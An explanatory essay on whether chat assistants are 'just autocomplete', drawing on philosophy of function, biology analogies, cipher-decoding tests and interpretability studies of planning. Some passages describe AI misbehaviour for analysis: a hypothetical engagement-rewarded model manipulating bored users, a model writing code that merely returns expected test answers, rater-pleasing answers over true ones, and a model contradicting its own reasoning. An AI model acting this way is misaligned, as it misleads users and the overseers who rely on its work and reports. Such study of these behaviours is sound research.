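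The tuned models were better at other forecasts. They won about four times as often as base models on single-round games, and about twice as often on choices between two lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues explain that tuned models' predictions lean towards what people ought to do, which is a good guide to simple decisions. After several rounds, people start to retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, and base models predict this behaviour better. The counts show which model in each pair was better, but not by how much.

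Tuned models also write less like many different authors. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers from an RLHF model to one question about Python and JavaScript, and nearly all of them repeated the same long passages in the same order. Such models also remained poor at next-token prediction after further training meant to restore it. A defender of the character view can reply that one character should sound consistent, but few people would answer a question a hundred times in the same phrases. Tuned models have also mostly lost the open-ended range of characters in the twenty-questions example.

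### Behaviour learned from reward

The character view has the most trouble explaining behaviour that reward could produce without any example in human writing. Such behaviour is possible in principle. Programs that started from random weights and trained on rewards alone, with no human games, have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, so their skill can't have come from imitating characters in text.

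Marks and colleagues describe how something similar might happen in an assistant. If a company rewarded its model for keeping users in the conversation, the model might learn to change character whenever the user seemed bored, until one character held the user's attention. The system as a whole would act as if it wanted to keep users online, even if none of the characters did. Nobody could discover this by studying the characters one at a time.

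There is little direct evidence that current assistants work like this. One study that the researchers cite found that fewer than 1% of the internal features it could identify were specific to the tuned model, and such features often concern things like refusals. Another found that small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. A third found that language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. So post-training can add abilities, but these results don't show how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from those added abilities.

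Some odd behaviour is hard to classify. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that it was, told the user that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true, which people don't normally do. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was trying to portray someone who is both knowledgeable and inclined to say no to simple arithmetic questions. They may be right, but if the view can explain both a consistent character and an inconsistent one, neither is much of a test of it. No one has shown that reward caused the mistake, either.

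*The persona selection model* predicts that much longer post-training will give models more opportunity to learn goals that belong to no character. It reports no noticeable decline in the accuracy of the character view during 2025, when developers greatly expanded that training, but says a decline could come later. A LessWrong commenter raised another possibility from the AI 2027 scenario, in which heavy reinforcement learning gradually distorts the character instead of replacing it.

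### What the character view shares with "just autocomplete"

People who hold the character view accept the output claim and agree that pretraining was next-token prediction. They also accept a revised function claim, in which the model predicts what the Assistant would say next rather than how a typical web page would continue.

People who hold that a tuned assistant still predicts text need not accept the "nothing more" claim. Marks and colleagues give a base model the start of a story in which Linda wants a reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know. The researchers therefore recommend reasoning about the Assistant's beliefs and goals much as one would about a person's. Shanahan and colleagues start from nearly the same description but warn against such reasoning,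 writing that there is "no-one at home". The two groups disagree about what a character is, and calling the model a predictor doesn't settle that.

"Prediction" also loses part of its meaning for a tuned assistant. Researchers can score a base model's predictions against existing documents. The closest equivalent for the Assistant is the set of example answers that people wrote for fine-tuning, but developers then reward replies that differ from those. If the model writes something unexpected, it may have predicted the Assistant badly, or the Assistant may not be quite the character people thought it was, and there is often no way to tell which.

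The view can still be tested by what it implies about training. It implied that teaching a model to write insecure code would change its answers about other subjects, and that this wouldn't happen if the training prompts asked for the insecure code. Both predictions could have turned out wrong, and someone who knew only that the model produces likely text would have had no particular reason to expect either.

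## Why a training objective does not settle what the trained system does

People who call a chat assistant "just autocomplete" often give its training as the reason. Written out, the argument has one premise and two steps:

1. Developers trained the system to predict the next token.
2. So predicting the next token is what it does.
3. So it does nothing more than that, and it doesn't understand, reason or plan.

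The "just autocomplete" description assumes that chat assistants are trained only to predict the next token. That was true of GPT-2, but today's chat assistants also go through post-training. Kelsey Piper raised this objection in The Argument, writing that today's assistants "are not, in fact, simply next-token predictors".

The step from line 1 to line 2 is also faulty, even for GPT-2, so naming the right objective would not fix the argument. A training objective is a rule for scoring a system's output. During training it determines which changes to the weights stay, but it doesn't describe what the changed weights compute. Inferring line 2 from line 1 is a levels error, which means treating a fact about how training shaped a system as a description of what the system now does or how it works inside.

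### Two models with the same loss

The pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to the true tokens. A training text might consist of the 100 sums of two one-digit numbers, from "0 + 0 = 0" to "9 + 9 = 18". One model could store all 100 answers in a table, and another could learn to add. If both give every correct answer a probability of 1, both have a loss of 0 on the answers, and selecting by loss alone would not favor either. Given "12 + 7 =", the model that learned to add writes 19, but the other model's table has no entry for that sum.

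Both models predict the next token, and the second does so by adding. The step from line 2 to line 3 therefore also fails, because a model can predict the next token and still be able to add.

The size of the network and the details of the training procedure make some solutions easier to reach than others. For example, a lookup table covering every possible input would not fit in the network. These facts help narrow down the mechanism, but they are not part of the training objective.

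The last step of the argument is the Redescription Fallacy, which Millière and Buckner see as part of a wider habit of trying to settle questions about neural networks by theory alone. They think researchers often can't work out what a model can do from just its architecture, learning objective, size and training data, and also have to study how the trained model behaves and what happens inside it.

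Behaviour alone does not settle how a system works either. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, in which a large and clever team of programmers had stored a good answer to anything a judge might ask. It would converse like an adult, but most philosophers would not call it intelligent. The table of sums works the same way on a much smaller scale. Millière and Buckner suggest assuming that a language model is a Blockhead, then checking whether the evidence refutes this. That is fair to people who say "just autocomplete", because it leaves the burden of proof with those who believe the models do more. Millière and Buckner think the evidence does refute the assumption, since language models can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs, although they can also repeat long stretches of that text from memory.

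### "Just a reward maximiser"

Someone who accepts Piper's correction might still repeat Dalvi's levels error by calling an assistant just a reward maximiser or a machine for winning approval. This description updates the objective but still confuses it with what the trained system does.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained systems do not generally optimise for reward. In the kind of reinforcement learning he discussed, a reward makes whatever computation led to it more likely to happen again, whether or not that computation was about reward.

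Suppose human raters reward two models for their answers about American presidents. One model works out who was president and says so. The other estimates which name the rater would like to see. As long as the raters know the correct answers, the two models give the same answers and earn the same rewards. On a subject about which the raters share a misconception, the first model would give the true answer and the second would give the popular one. Further training with those raters would push the first model towards the popular answer, but until then nobody could tell from the rewards which kind of model they had.

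*Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes a success metric from a target state. A success metric scores a system's performance, and training uses the score to change the system. A target state is something the system acts to bring about. The difference is clear when training ends before release, because the released system still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback. People learn and act at the same time, which may be why the two notions are easy to confuse.

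A model asked to write a program that passes certain tests sometimes writes one that just returns the answers the tests expect. This is good evidence that its training rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. It does not by itself prove Turner wrong, because a model that had picked up a habit of satisfying tests would cheat in the same way as one that was after reward. To tell them apart, researchers would need a case where the two would act differently, such as a chance to raise the reward without passing any tests.

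Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking models. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about it. A model's reward function isn't enough to determine whether this has happened, so researchers have to examine the model itself.

### Why the warbler flew south

Biologists have long argued about a similar confusion. Mayr (1961) asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and he gave four causes that he considered equally legitimate. He called two of them proximate causes. A cold air mass had arrived that day, and the shortening days had already made the bird ready to migrate. He called the other two ultimate causes. An insect-eating bird would starve in New Hampshire in winter, and the warbler's species had evolved a genetic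 constitution that responds to cues like cold air and shorter days. A screech owl nesting beside the warbler lacked this constitution and stayed.

The threat of starvation explains why warblers migrate, but it doesn't follow that this warbler was thinking about winter. The cold air and the short days don't make that threat irrelevant, either. Mayr thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that one side was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones. He quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb on why tadpoles grow legs. Earlier writers had called it an adaptation to life on land, and Loeb replied that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes it grow legs at any time, even when it is far too young to live on land. The hormone explains how the legs grow, and the adaptation helps explain why frogs have a system that grows them.

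Describing a chatbot as predicting text does not rule out that it is working out an answer, just as describing a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to land does not rule out that thyroid hormone makes them grow.

Some biologists have since criticised Mayr's terms. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping "ultimate cause" because people use it both for the history of a trait and for what the trait is good for. *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes* describes it as uncontroversial that the two kinds of cause answer different questions, but objects that Mayr separated them too strictly. Strict separation would be a mistake for chat assistants too. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that get scored, so how it works now affects how training changes it. Explaining the training still isn't the same as explaining how the model produces an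 answer.

A list that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen published in 1963 avoids Haig's problem. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, summarises it as four things people may want to know when they ask why an animal does something. Applied to an assistant that answers "Rutherford B. Hayes", they would be:

- the mechanism, or what the network computes between reading the question and giving "Rutherford" a high probability
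- the development, or how pretraining and post-training changed the network's weights
- the current function, such as telling the user who was president
- the evolutionary history, for which the nearest equivalent is the series of earlier models whose designs and training methods developers kept

"They trained it to predict the next word" partly explains how a chat assistant was developed. People who say "just autocomplete" treat that statement as an explanation of how the assistant works or what its function is.

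Evolutionary psychologists make a similar point about goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who describe organisms as "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". If human tastes adjusted to maximise reproductive success, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They generally don't, because human taste buds are adapted to conditions in which calories were scarcer.

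A system can also pursue a goal while executing the procedures that selection gave it. A chess program only carries out instructions, but those instructions may include a search for winning moves. A language model might likewise contain a procedure that explicitly forecasts how a document will continue, but the training objective alone doesn't establish whether it does.

### Scott Alexander's nested levels

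Some of Piper's commenters replied that the later training only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander took up their objection in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He left post-training largely aside and argued that the commenters were confusing levels, of which he described four:

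| | In a person | In a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost process | Evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction | Companies, which design for profit |
| Learning process | The brain predicts what the senses will report next | Pretraining on the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge of the world and ordinary ways of thinking | The same |
| What carries it out | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of activity in an artificial network |

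Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners reproduce, but people can do mathematics without thinking about sex, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander says children also learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult who carries the one doesn't feel that she is predicting anything. He thinks that training a language model to predict text likewise doesn't settle how it works internally, and supports this with interpretability research (the study of what happens inside trained models) on how Claude predicts line breaks.

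Alexander admits that the popular version of his analogy, which compares next-token prediction to reproduction, is "slightly off", since reproduction belongs in the first row of the table and next-token prediction in the second. He still thinks the popular version might teach the point better, because many readers have never heard that the brain might learn by predicting.

Two birds that Mayr describes show the difference between the first two rows. A young cowbird grows up in another species' nest, and when it becomes independent it seeks out other young cowbirds, although it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose accepts the first moving thing it can follow as its parent. Evolution gave the cowbird a specific preference, but it gave the goose only an ability to form one. If a gosling follows a farmer, it does so because it evolved to follow something and the farmer was the first moving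 thing it could follow. People are mostly like the goose. *Two notions of a goal* avoids the comparison with evolution because humans are born with very few target states and learn the rest from feedback during their lives.

Alexander's second row relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when its predictions are wrong. He calls this "a very close (not exact) analogue" of pretraining. If the theory is wrong, his claim that people are also predictors loses most of its support.

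Even if the brain does work by prediction, prediction plays a different role there than in a chatbot. One Astral Codex Ten reader objected that talk of prediction leaves out people's motives for saying something, and that people also generate words and evaluate them before speaking. A person can predict a sound without saying it, whereas a program draws a chatbot's words directly from the model's next-token probabilities. Alexander writes that on the levels where AI is a next-token predictor, people are predictors too, but that seems wrong at the level the output claim is about, where words are produced. The brain can also compare its prediction with what the person then senses, while a chatbot writing a reply supplies the next token itself, and its weights normally don't change.

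These objections weaken the comparison with people, but Alexander's main argument doesn't depend on that comparison. The examples of the monk and the mathematics problem are enough to show that a process can select for one thing and produce something that spends its time on another.

Some readers thought the post argued that language models are about as intelligent as people. As another reader pointed out, the post says only that "it's just a next token predictor" doesn't help decide whether the models are.

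People can also make the levels error in reverse. A commenter mocked an essay about the brain by comparing its reasoning to the claim that Space Invaders can't be a Python game because it is about shooting invaders, not programming in Python. Arguing that a chatbot answers questions and therefore doesn't produce text one token at a time would be the same mistake.

### Play-Doh and WD-40

Philosophers have also argued that chat assistants have functions beyond predicting tokens. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) begin by asking why anyone who wants a humble description of a language model would stop at token prediction rather than say that it only crunches numbers. They reply that training adjusted those numbers to predict tokens, so the model is a token predictor as well as a number cruncher. But if training justifies adding that description,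 later training can justify adding others.

Their main example is Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and the manufacturer then sold it as a toy, added colours and made moulds for it. It became a toy because both its use and its development changed. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts, but many people use it as a lubricant. As far as Grzankowski and colleagues can tell, the company hasn't changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so they conclude that it is still "just a water displacer".

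By this standard, GPT-3 was like WD-40 when people got it to answer trivia questions by laying out the prompt as a list, because OpenAI hadn't developed the text predictor for that use. InstructGPT was like Play-Doh, because OpenAI had changed the weights to make it follow instructions. Grzankowski and colleagues think that fine-tuning and RLHF likewise make chat assistants more than next-token predictors.

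This is a good argument against the outdated premise, but it doesn't address the levels error because it still relies on the assumption that a product's development determines what it is. The WD-40 example does address that error, though Grzankowski and colleagues probably didn't intend it to. They say that WD-40 is good at lubricating, even though they deny that it is a lubricant. If so, calling it "just a water displacer" describes its purpose and is not evidence against its abilities. A chat assistant could be "just a next-token predictor" in the same sense and still reason well.

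A product can do harm that has nothing to do with its purpose. So even if chat assistants were only next-token predictors, they might still pose an existential threat, though some writers worry that this would be hard to explain.

Their second argument compares a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. The first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain the difference. This argument seems decisive against anyone who offers "it predicts the next token" as a full explanation of an answer.

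Grzankowski and colleagues compare this kind of explanation to the gene's-eye view of evolution, popularised by Richard Dawkins, which treats genes as the only things natural selection acts on. They object that some pieces of DNA spread by copying themselves even though this disrupts the genome they belong to. Explaining such cases requires following selection among whole genomes as well as among genes. They also borrow a distinction from the biologist and philosopher David Hull between replicators, which organisms copy and pass on, and interactors, which deal with the world and so determine which replicators survive. In their comparison, next-token prediction is the method that assembles a paragraph, and the paragraph has an organisation that a token-by-token account leaves out. The comparison is loose, because tokens in a reply don't copy themselves or compete to survive, and the baseball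 example supports the same point without the biology.

In developing the comparison, they conflate pretraining with reinforcement learning. They describe a learner that picks a response at random and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds, and then write of "reinforcement learning targeted on next token prediction". Pretraining doesn't depend on the model guessing correctly, because the training program has the true token. If the true next token is "Hayes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, pretraining raises that probability straight away. A learner rewarded only for its own correct guesses would need about 100 attempts on average to get its first reward.

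The two methods also lead to different results. Grzankowski and colleagues say their learner eventually chooses the best responses almost all the time, whereas pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training text. This mistake does not undermine their Play-Doh argument, because there they treat RLHF as a separate stage with its own objective.

### If history decides what something is for

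The best defence of the function claim is that history determines function, in at least one ordinary sense of the word. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a theory of this kind. Roughly, an item has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did something, and it exists because they did it. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners pass on the genes for hearts. An item can also get its function from its producer, if the producer had a function of its own and made the item as a means of performing it. Millikan intends the theory to cover learned behaviour, words and tools as well as organs.

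A defender of "just autocomplete" could apply this theory to a language model. During pretraining, each version of the weights is a copy of the previous one with small changes that should improve prediction, so the defender could conclude that the weights are for predicting text. The theory doesn't fit perfectly, because the training procedure calculates each change instead of choosing among rival copies, but a theory that covers learned behaviour can probably cover this case too.

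On this theory, evidence that tuned models predict badly wouldn't refute the claim that their function is to predict. A diseased heart's function is still to pump, even if it can't, and a broken can opener is still a can opener. Likewise, a chat assistant that gives poor odds on a coin flip could still have prediction as its function.

Millikan distinguishes having a function from functioning as something. A rock can function as a paperweight without having that purpose. The philosopher Robert Cummins had defined a part's function as what it contributes to the system it belongs to, regardless of the part's history. By that definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain in the water cycle. In a later paper, Millikan calls Cummins's sense of the word "equally legitimate". In that sense, the model inside a chatbot has the function of supplying next-token probabilities to the program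 that draws the tokens, which is close to the output claim. The whole system may also function as a tutor or a translator.

Even if prediction is a chat assistant's proper function, the "nothing more" claim doesn't follow. Knowing that hearts are for pumping doesn't explain how they pump. Millikan imagines an exact double of a person that comes into being by accident. On her theory, the double's heart doesn't have the function of circulating blood, because it has the wrong history, though it would do so just as well. Likewise, a file of random numbers that happened to match Claude's weights would have no proper function, but a system running on those numbers would write the same working code as Claude.

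Understanding is a harder case than writing code, because Millikan uses proper functions to explain how thoughts and words can be about things. On such an account, whether a system understands anything could depend on its history. But pretraining may have preserved some pattern of activity because it tracked who was president in which year, which helped the model predict history books. The pattern's function could then be to track presidents. A defender of "just autocomplete" would have to show that the model has no such patterns, and can't do that by citing the training objective.

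Millikan's theory doesn't make prediction a chat assistant's only function. It allows an item to have several functions and sets no limit on when the relevant history took place. The assistant's history includes post-training, which changed its weights according to how people and reward models rated its answers.

### Recent history

Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that only selection in the recent past should determine a trait's function. Schwartz explains why. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, and only later become useful for flight. Bones may have started as a store of phosphates. If the earliest selection fixed a trait's function, biologists would often have to name the wrong function, and many of them don't know what that selection favoured. The recent-history view also explains why vestigial traits have no function, although they once had one.

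On this view, post-training matters more than pretraining because it came later, even if it used only a small share of the computing. A chat assistant's function would be something like giving answers that people approve of. Prediction would also remain a function of some systems, such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI still trained partly on predicting ordinary text in the last stage.

It isn't obvious what should count as recent. The philosopher Paul Griffiths suggested a period long enough for a useless trait to start to decay, as sight does in species that live in caves. Models become worse at predicting ordinary documents after RLHF, which resembles the start of this decay. But they keep most of the skill, either because it still helps them write good answers or because the later training was too short to remove it.

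Schwartz has a more serious objection to the recent-history view. A useful trait may survive without any recent selection for its usefulness, because every individual has it or because something else eliminates those who lack it. For example, biologists studied mice without a gene called Syk to confirm its role in developing certain immune cells. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also affects blood vessels. Selection may therefore maintain the gene because of its effect on blood vessels, even though its role in the immune system is also useful.

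Schwartz proposes that a trait has a function if selection once favoured it for that effect, perhaps long ago, and the effect has recently contributed to survival and reproduction. By this definition, prediction can still be a function of the assistant, because pretraining selected for it and the ability to continue "Rutherford" with "B. Hayes" still contributes to answers that people approve of. Answering questions is also a function, because post-training selected for it and it is a large part of why companies keep these systems running.

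### What an objective does predict

Knowing how developers trained a system still helps predict what it will do. A base model pretrained on web pages may well continue a false claim about vaccines with similar claims. If raters prefer long answers, an assistant trained on their ratings will probably write long ones. A tuned assistant may also keep habits from pretraining, and researchers have looked for these habits, which they call "embers of autoregression".

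Such predictions are reasonable until other evidence overturns them. They are most reliable when the training worked well and the new situation resembles the training. The loss is enough to predict that both models will answer the 100 sums correctly, but not to predict which of them will answer "12 + 7" correctly.

Someone who knows only that warblers eat insects can predict that they will leave New Hampshire before winter. The same person might expect a warbler in a warm aviary full of insects to feel no urge to go. But if Mayr was right about day length, the bird will still get ready to migrate as the days grow shorter.

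## What tests of trained models show

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues at Princeton, 2023) works out from the pretraining task where a text predictor should go wrong when people use it for something else. "Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.

### Decoding likely and unlikely sentences

Their main prediction was that a model would be more accurate when the right answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One such task is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Anyone who can count back 13 places can decode a message, whether or not it makes sense.

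The prediction comes from Bayes' rule. The probability that a coded message stands for a certain sentence is proportional to

p(message | sentence) × p(sentence)

The second factor can affect the answer when a model is slightly unsure of the letters. It has no effect for a perfect decoder, because the first factor is then zero for every wrong sentence. In one test, the correct answer ended "their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose a model gives the coded message a probability of 0.9 if the word was "chanted" and 0.05 if it was "changed", but considers "changed" 100 times more likely in such a sentence. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the model will write "changed" about 85% of the time. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

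"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-4 is worse at decoding a simple cipher when the answer is an unlikely string of words. The test used 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Replacing some words in each sentence produced a less likely version, which in this case was a question about dogs climbing a jungle. Shuffling the words of that version produced a third set that was hardly English. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

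*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024) predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same kind. One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it is over 100 times more common there than a shift of 12. GPT-4 was tested on every shift from 1 to 25. It decoded at least half the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. For one message with a shift of 10, it produced "To be or not to be", which did not match the encoded letters.

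*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used shift ciphers because they separate how common a task is from how many steps it takes. A shift of 13 takes the most steps to undo letter by letter, since larger shifts are quicker to undo by counting forwards. The peak at 13 therefore doesn't come from that shift being easy.

These results support the training claim. All five models in the journal article were post-trained, yet their errors still followed a pattern the researchers had predicted from pretraining alone. But the researchers didn't compare them with base models, and they point out that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to how likely a text is. The pattern therefore shows that learning from text affected the models, but not that the learning had to be next-token prediction.

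The article goes further and concludes that language models simply "are statistical next-word prediction systems". This is the function claim, which the cipher results don't establish. McCoy and colleagues compare the embers to human back pain, which biologists trace partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. Back pain is good evidence that people's ancestors walked on four legs, but it doesn't show that people still do. The group says that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them, and it finds it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode ciphers at all.

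### How much survives reinforcement learning

OpenAI gave o1 a different kind of later training, using reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. To see whether the pattern would persist, McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave the September 2024 preview version some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely.

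o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both likely and unlikely sentences, but the gap between the two types was no smaller, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1's error rate was about a sixth of GPT-4's on likely sentences, where GPT-4 was already stronger, and about three fifths of GPT-4's on unlikely ones.

The effect of how common a task is shrank much more. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare tasks, though its scores were often too close to 100% to reveal a difference. The researchers therefore made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the hidden sentence was unlikely, it was also better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12.

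OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used, which gave another measure of difficulty. When o1 had to make an acronym from the first letters of some words, it was right 100% of the time. With the second letters, it was right 99.9% of the time but used far more tokens, a difference that users could not have noticed from the answers alone.

o1 and GPT-4 may differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't described, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026) offers a possible explanation for why the preference for likely text survived. It gave base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning the same partial mathematics answers, and compared their probabilities for the next token at each position. The probabilities differed most on the first two tokens and were similar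 from then on. If o1's training worked the same way, which nobody outside OpenAI can check, most of its reasoning would still come from probabilities close to those of its base model, including a preference for likely text.

Later cipher tests are less direct. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, a chat model without o1's training in reasoning, on 25 texts of ordinary words and 25 of made-up ones. When it could answer as it liked, it decoded them as follows:

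| | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Made-up words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The advantage of ordinary words is large at every shift. With so few texts, the differences along the bottom row amount to only one to three messages, so they don't show that a shift of 6 was easier. Musawi and Lu think GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of some English words. The Bayesian argument would also explain the advantage, and their test can't distinguish the two explanations.

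GPT-4o was also asked to write out a table of which letter stands for which before giving its answer. Nearly all its tables were usable, and those were always correct. But with made-up words and a shift of 3, only 6% of its final answers were right, counting encoding and decoding together. GPT-4o could therefore state the rule and still fail to apply it. A person who wrote the same table would probably make only occasional mistakes. This is some evidence for the "nothing more" claim, at least if understanding a rule includes being able to use it, but it concerns one model from 2024.

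*Strategy-Induct* (2026), which develops a method for writing better prompts, found that its prompts helped most on the less common shifts. This suggests that the models had more room to improve there. The models tested included some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini at a low-effort setting, but all were well behind the best models of 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the original test on those newer models, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains. A model that can run code can avoid the problem by writing a short program to shift the letters.

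### A rhyme chosen before the line

Critics of chat assistants often infer that a system that writes one token at a time can't plan ahead. Anthropic tested this with poetry in an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in March 2025. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet when the first line ends in "grab it". The researchers had expected the model to write most of the second line without much forethought and look for a rhyme at the end. To test this, they built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, which breaks its internal activity down into features, patterns of activity that each tend to occur with one concept, such as rabbits. At the line break, before the model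 had written any of the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit", both of which rhyme with "grab it".

To test whether the model used those features, the researchers changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

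The model wrote a new line that led up to the new word. If it had left the rhyme until last, the researchers could have changed the final word, but the words before it would have stayed the same. This evidence required an intervention partway through the writing, so neither Benzon's finished stories nor Claude's finished couplet could provide it.

The experiment is direct evidence against one part of the "nothing more" claim, that these systems don't plan, but it is little evidence against the output or function claims. The model still produced the line one token at a time, and choosing a rhyme early is a good way to predict a poem, since poets do it too.

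The plan was also only one line long. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases may be unusually clear. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as qualitative and proposes much simpler tests for planning, which researchers could apply more widely.

### Models that hardly plan

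Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They set two conditions for calling something a plan. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that fit. A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". That would meet only the first condition, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

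In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, models had to complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model can reliably choose "an" over "a" only if it already represents the noun in some form. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights wrote "a" every time, while the 14-billion version wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the coming noun, the models became less likely to write "an". When they made those features five times stronger in cases where a model had failed, the model usually did better.

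The larger models also planned ahead when given sentences in which some dogs leave and asked to continue "Now there". The choice between "is" and "are" depends on the number that comes after it. This test addresses the objection that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit and so not look ahead at all, because "is 1" is hardly a fixed phrase. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

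The results were different for rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines, and the larger models wrote a rhyming second line more than half the time. These models often identified a suitable rhyme early, but even they seldom shaped the middle of the line to lead up to it, which is much how Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude to rhyme.

The results of *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026) do not necessarily contradict this. The study trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to guess the coming rhyme from a model's internal values. In Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the probes did best at the last word of the first line and at the line break after it. At the line break, the information appeared only in larger models. But a probe shows only that the information is present. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict several future tokens of a model that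 always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although such a model has nothing to plan.

All these models write by the same loop, but Claude planned a line of verse, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model planned a word or two ahead, and the smallest models didn't plan even that far. The output claim is true of all of them, so it can't be used to identify which ones plan.

### Counting characters to predict a line break

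The line-break study that Scott Alexander cited concerns actual next-token prediction. Many documents in the pretraining text have lines of a fixed width, so a model sometimes has to predict a line break as the next token. The width may differ between documents, and the model receives tokens, not individual characters.

Suppose the lines of a document are up to 60 characters long, and the current one has reached 54. The word "tea" would fit after a space, but "president" wouldn't, so if "president" is the next word, the next token should be a line break. A model that gets this right has to keep track of how many characters the line has, how long lines usually are in this document, and how long the next word is likely to be.

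*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens in the current line, and the running count corresponds to a position along a curve in the space of its internal values, with similar counts at nearby positions. Different features are active along different stretches of the curve, and the researchers compare these features to cells in an animal's brain that respond to particular places. Parts of the network called attention heads then twist the curve in a way that lets the model estimate how much room is left on the line.

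Claude predicts line breaks by counting and comparing lengths. The function claim is true here, because the model is predicting, but it doesn't follow that the model is doing "nothing more", just as it didn't follow for the model that learned to add.

Post-training does not seem necessary for such abilities. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a small model that researchers trained only to predict line breaks in artificial text. Its accuracy rose sharply when a similar curve for counting characters formed. Removing that part of the model's activity had no effect early in training, but had a growing effect as the curve formed. Training on prediction was enough to produce the counting, though perhaps only because the model had so many occasions to count in that text.

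### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different argument from the output claim in talks in 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, and that errors are independent. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

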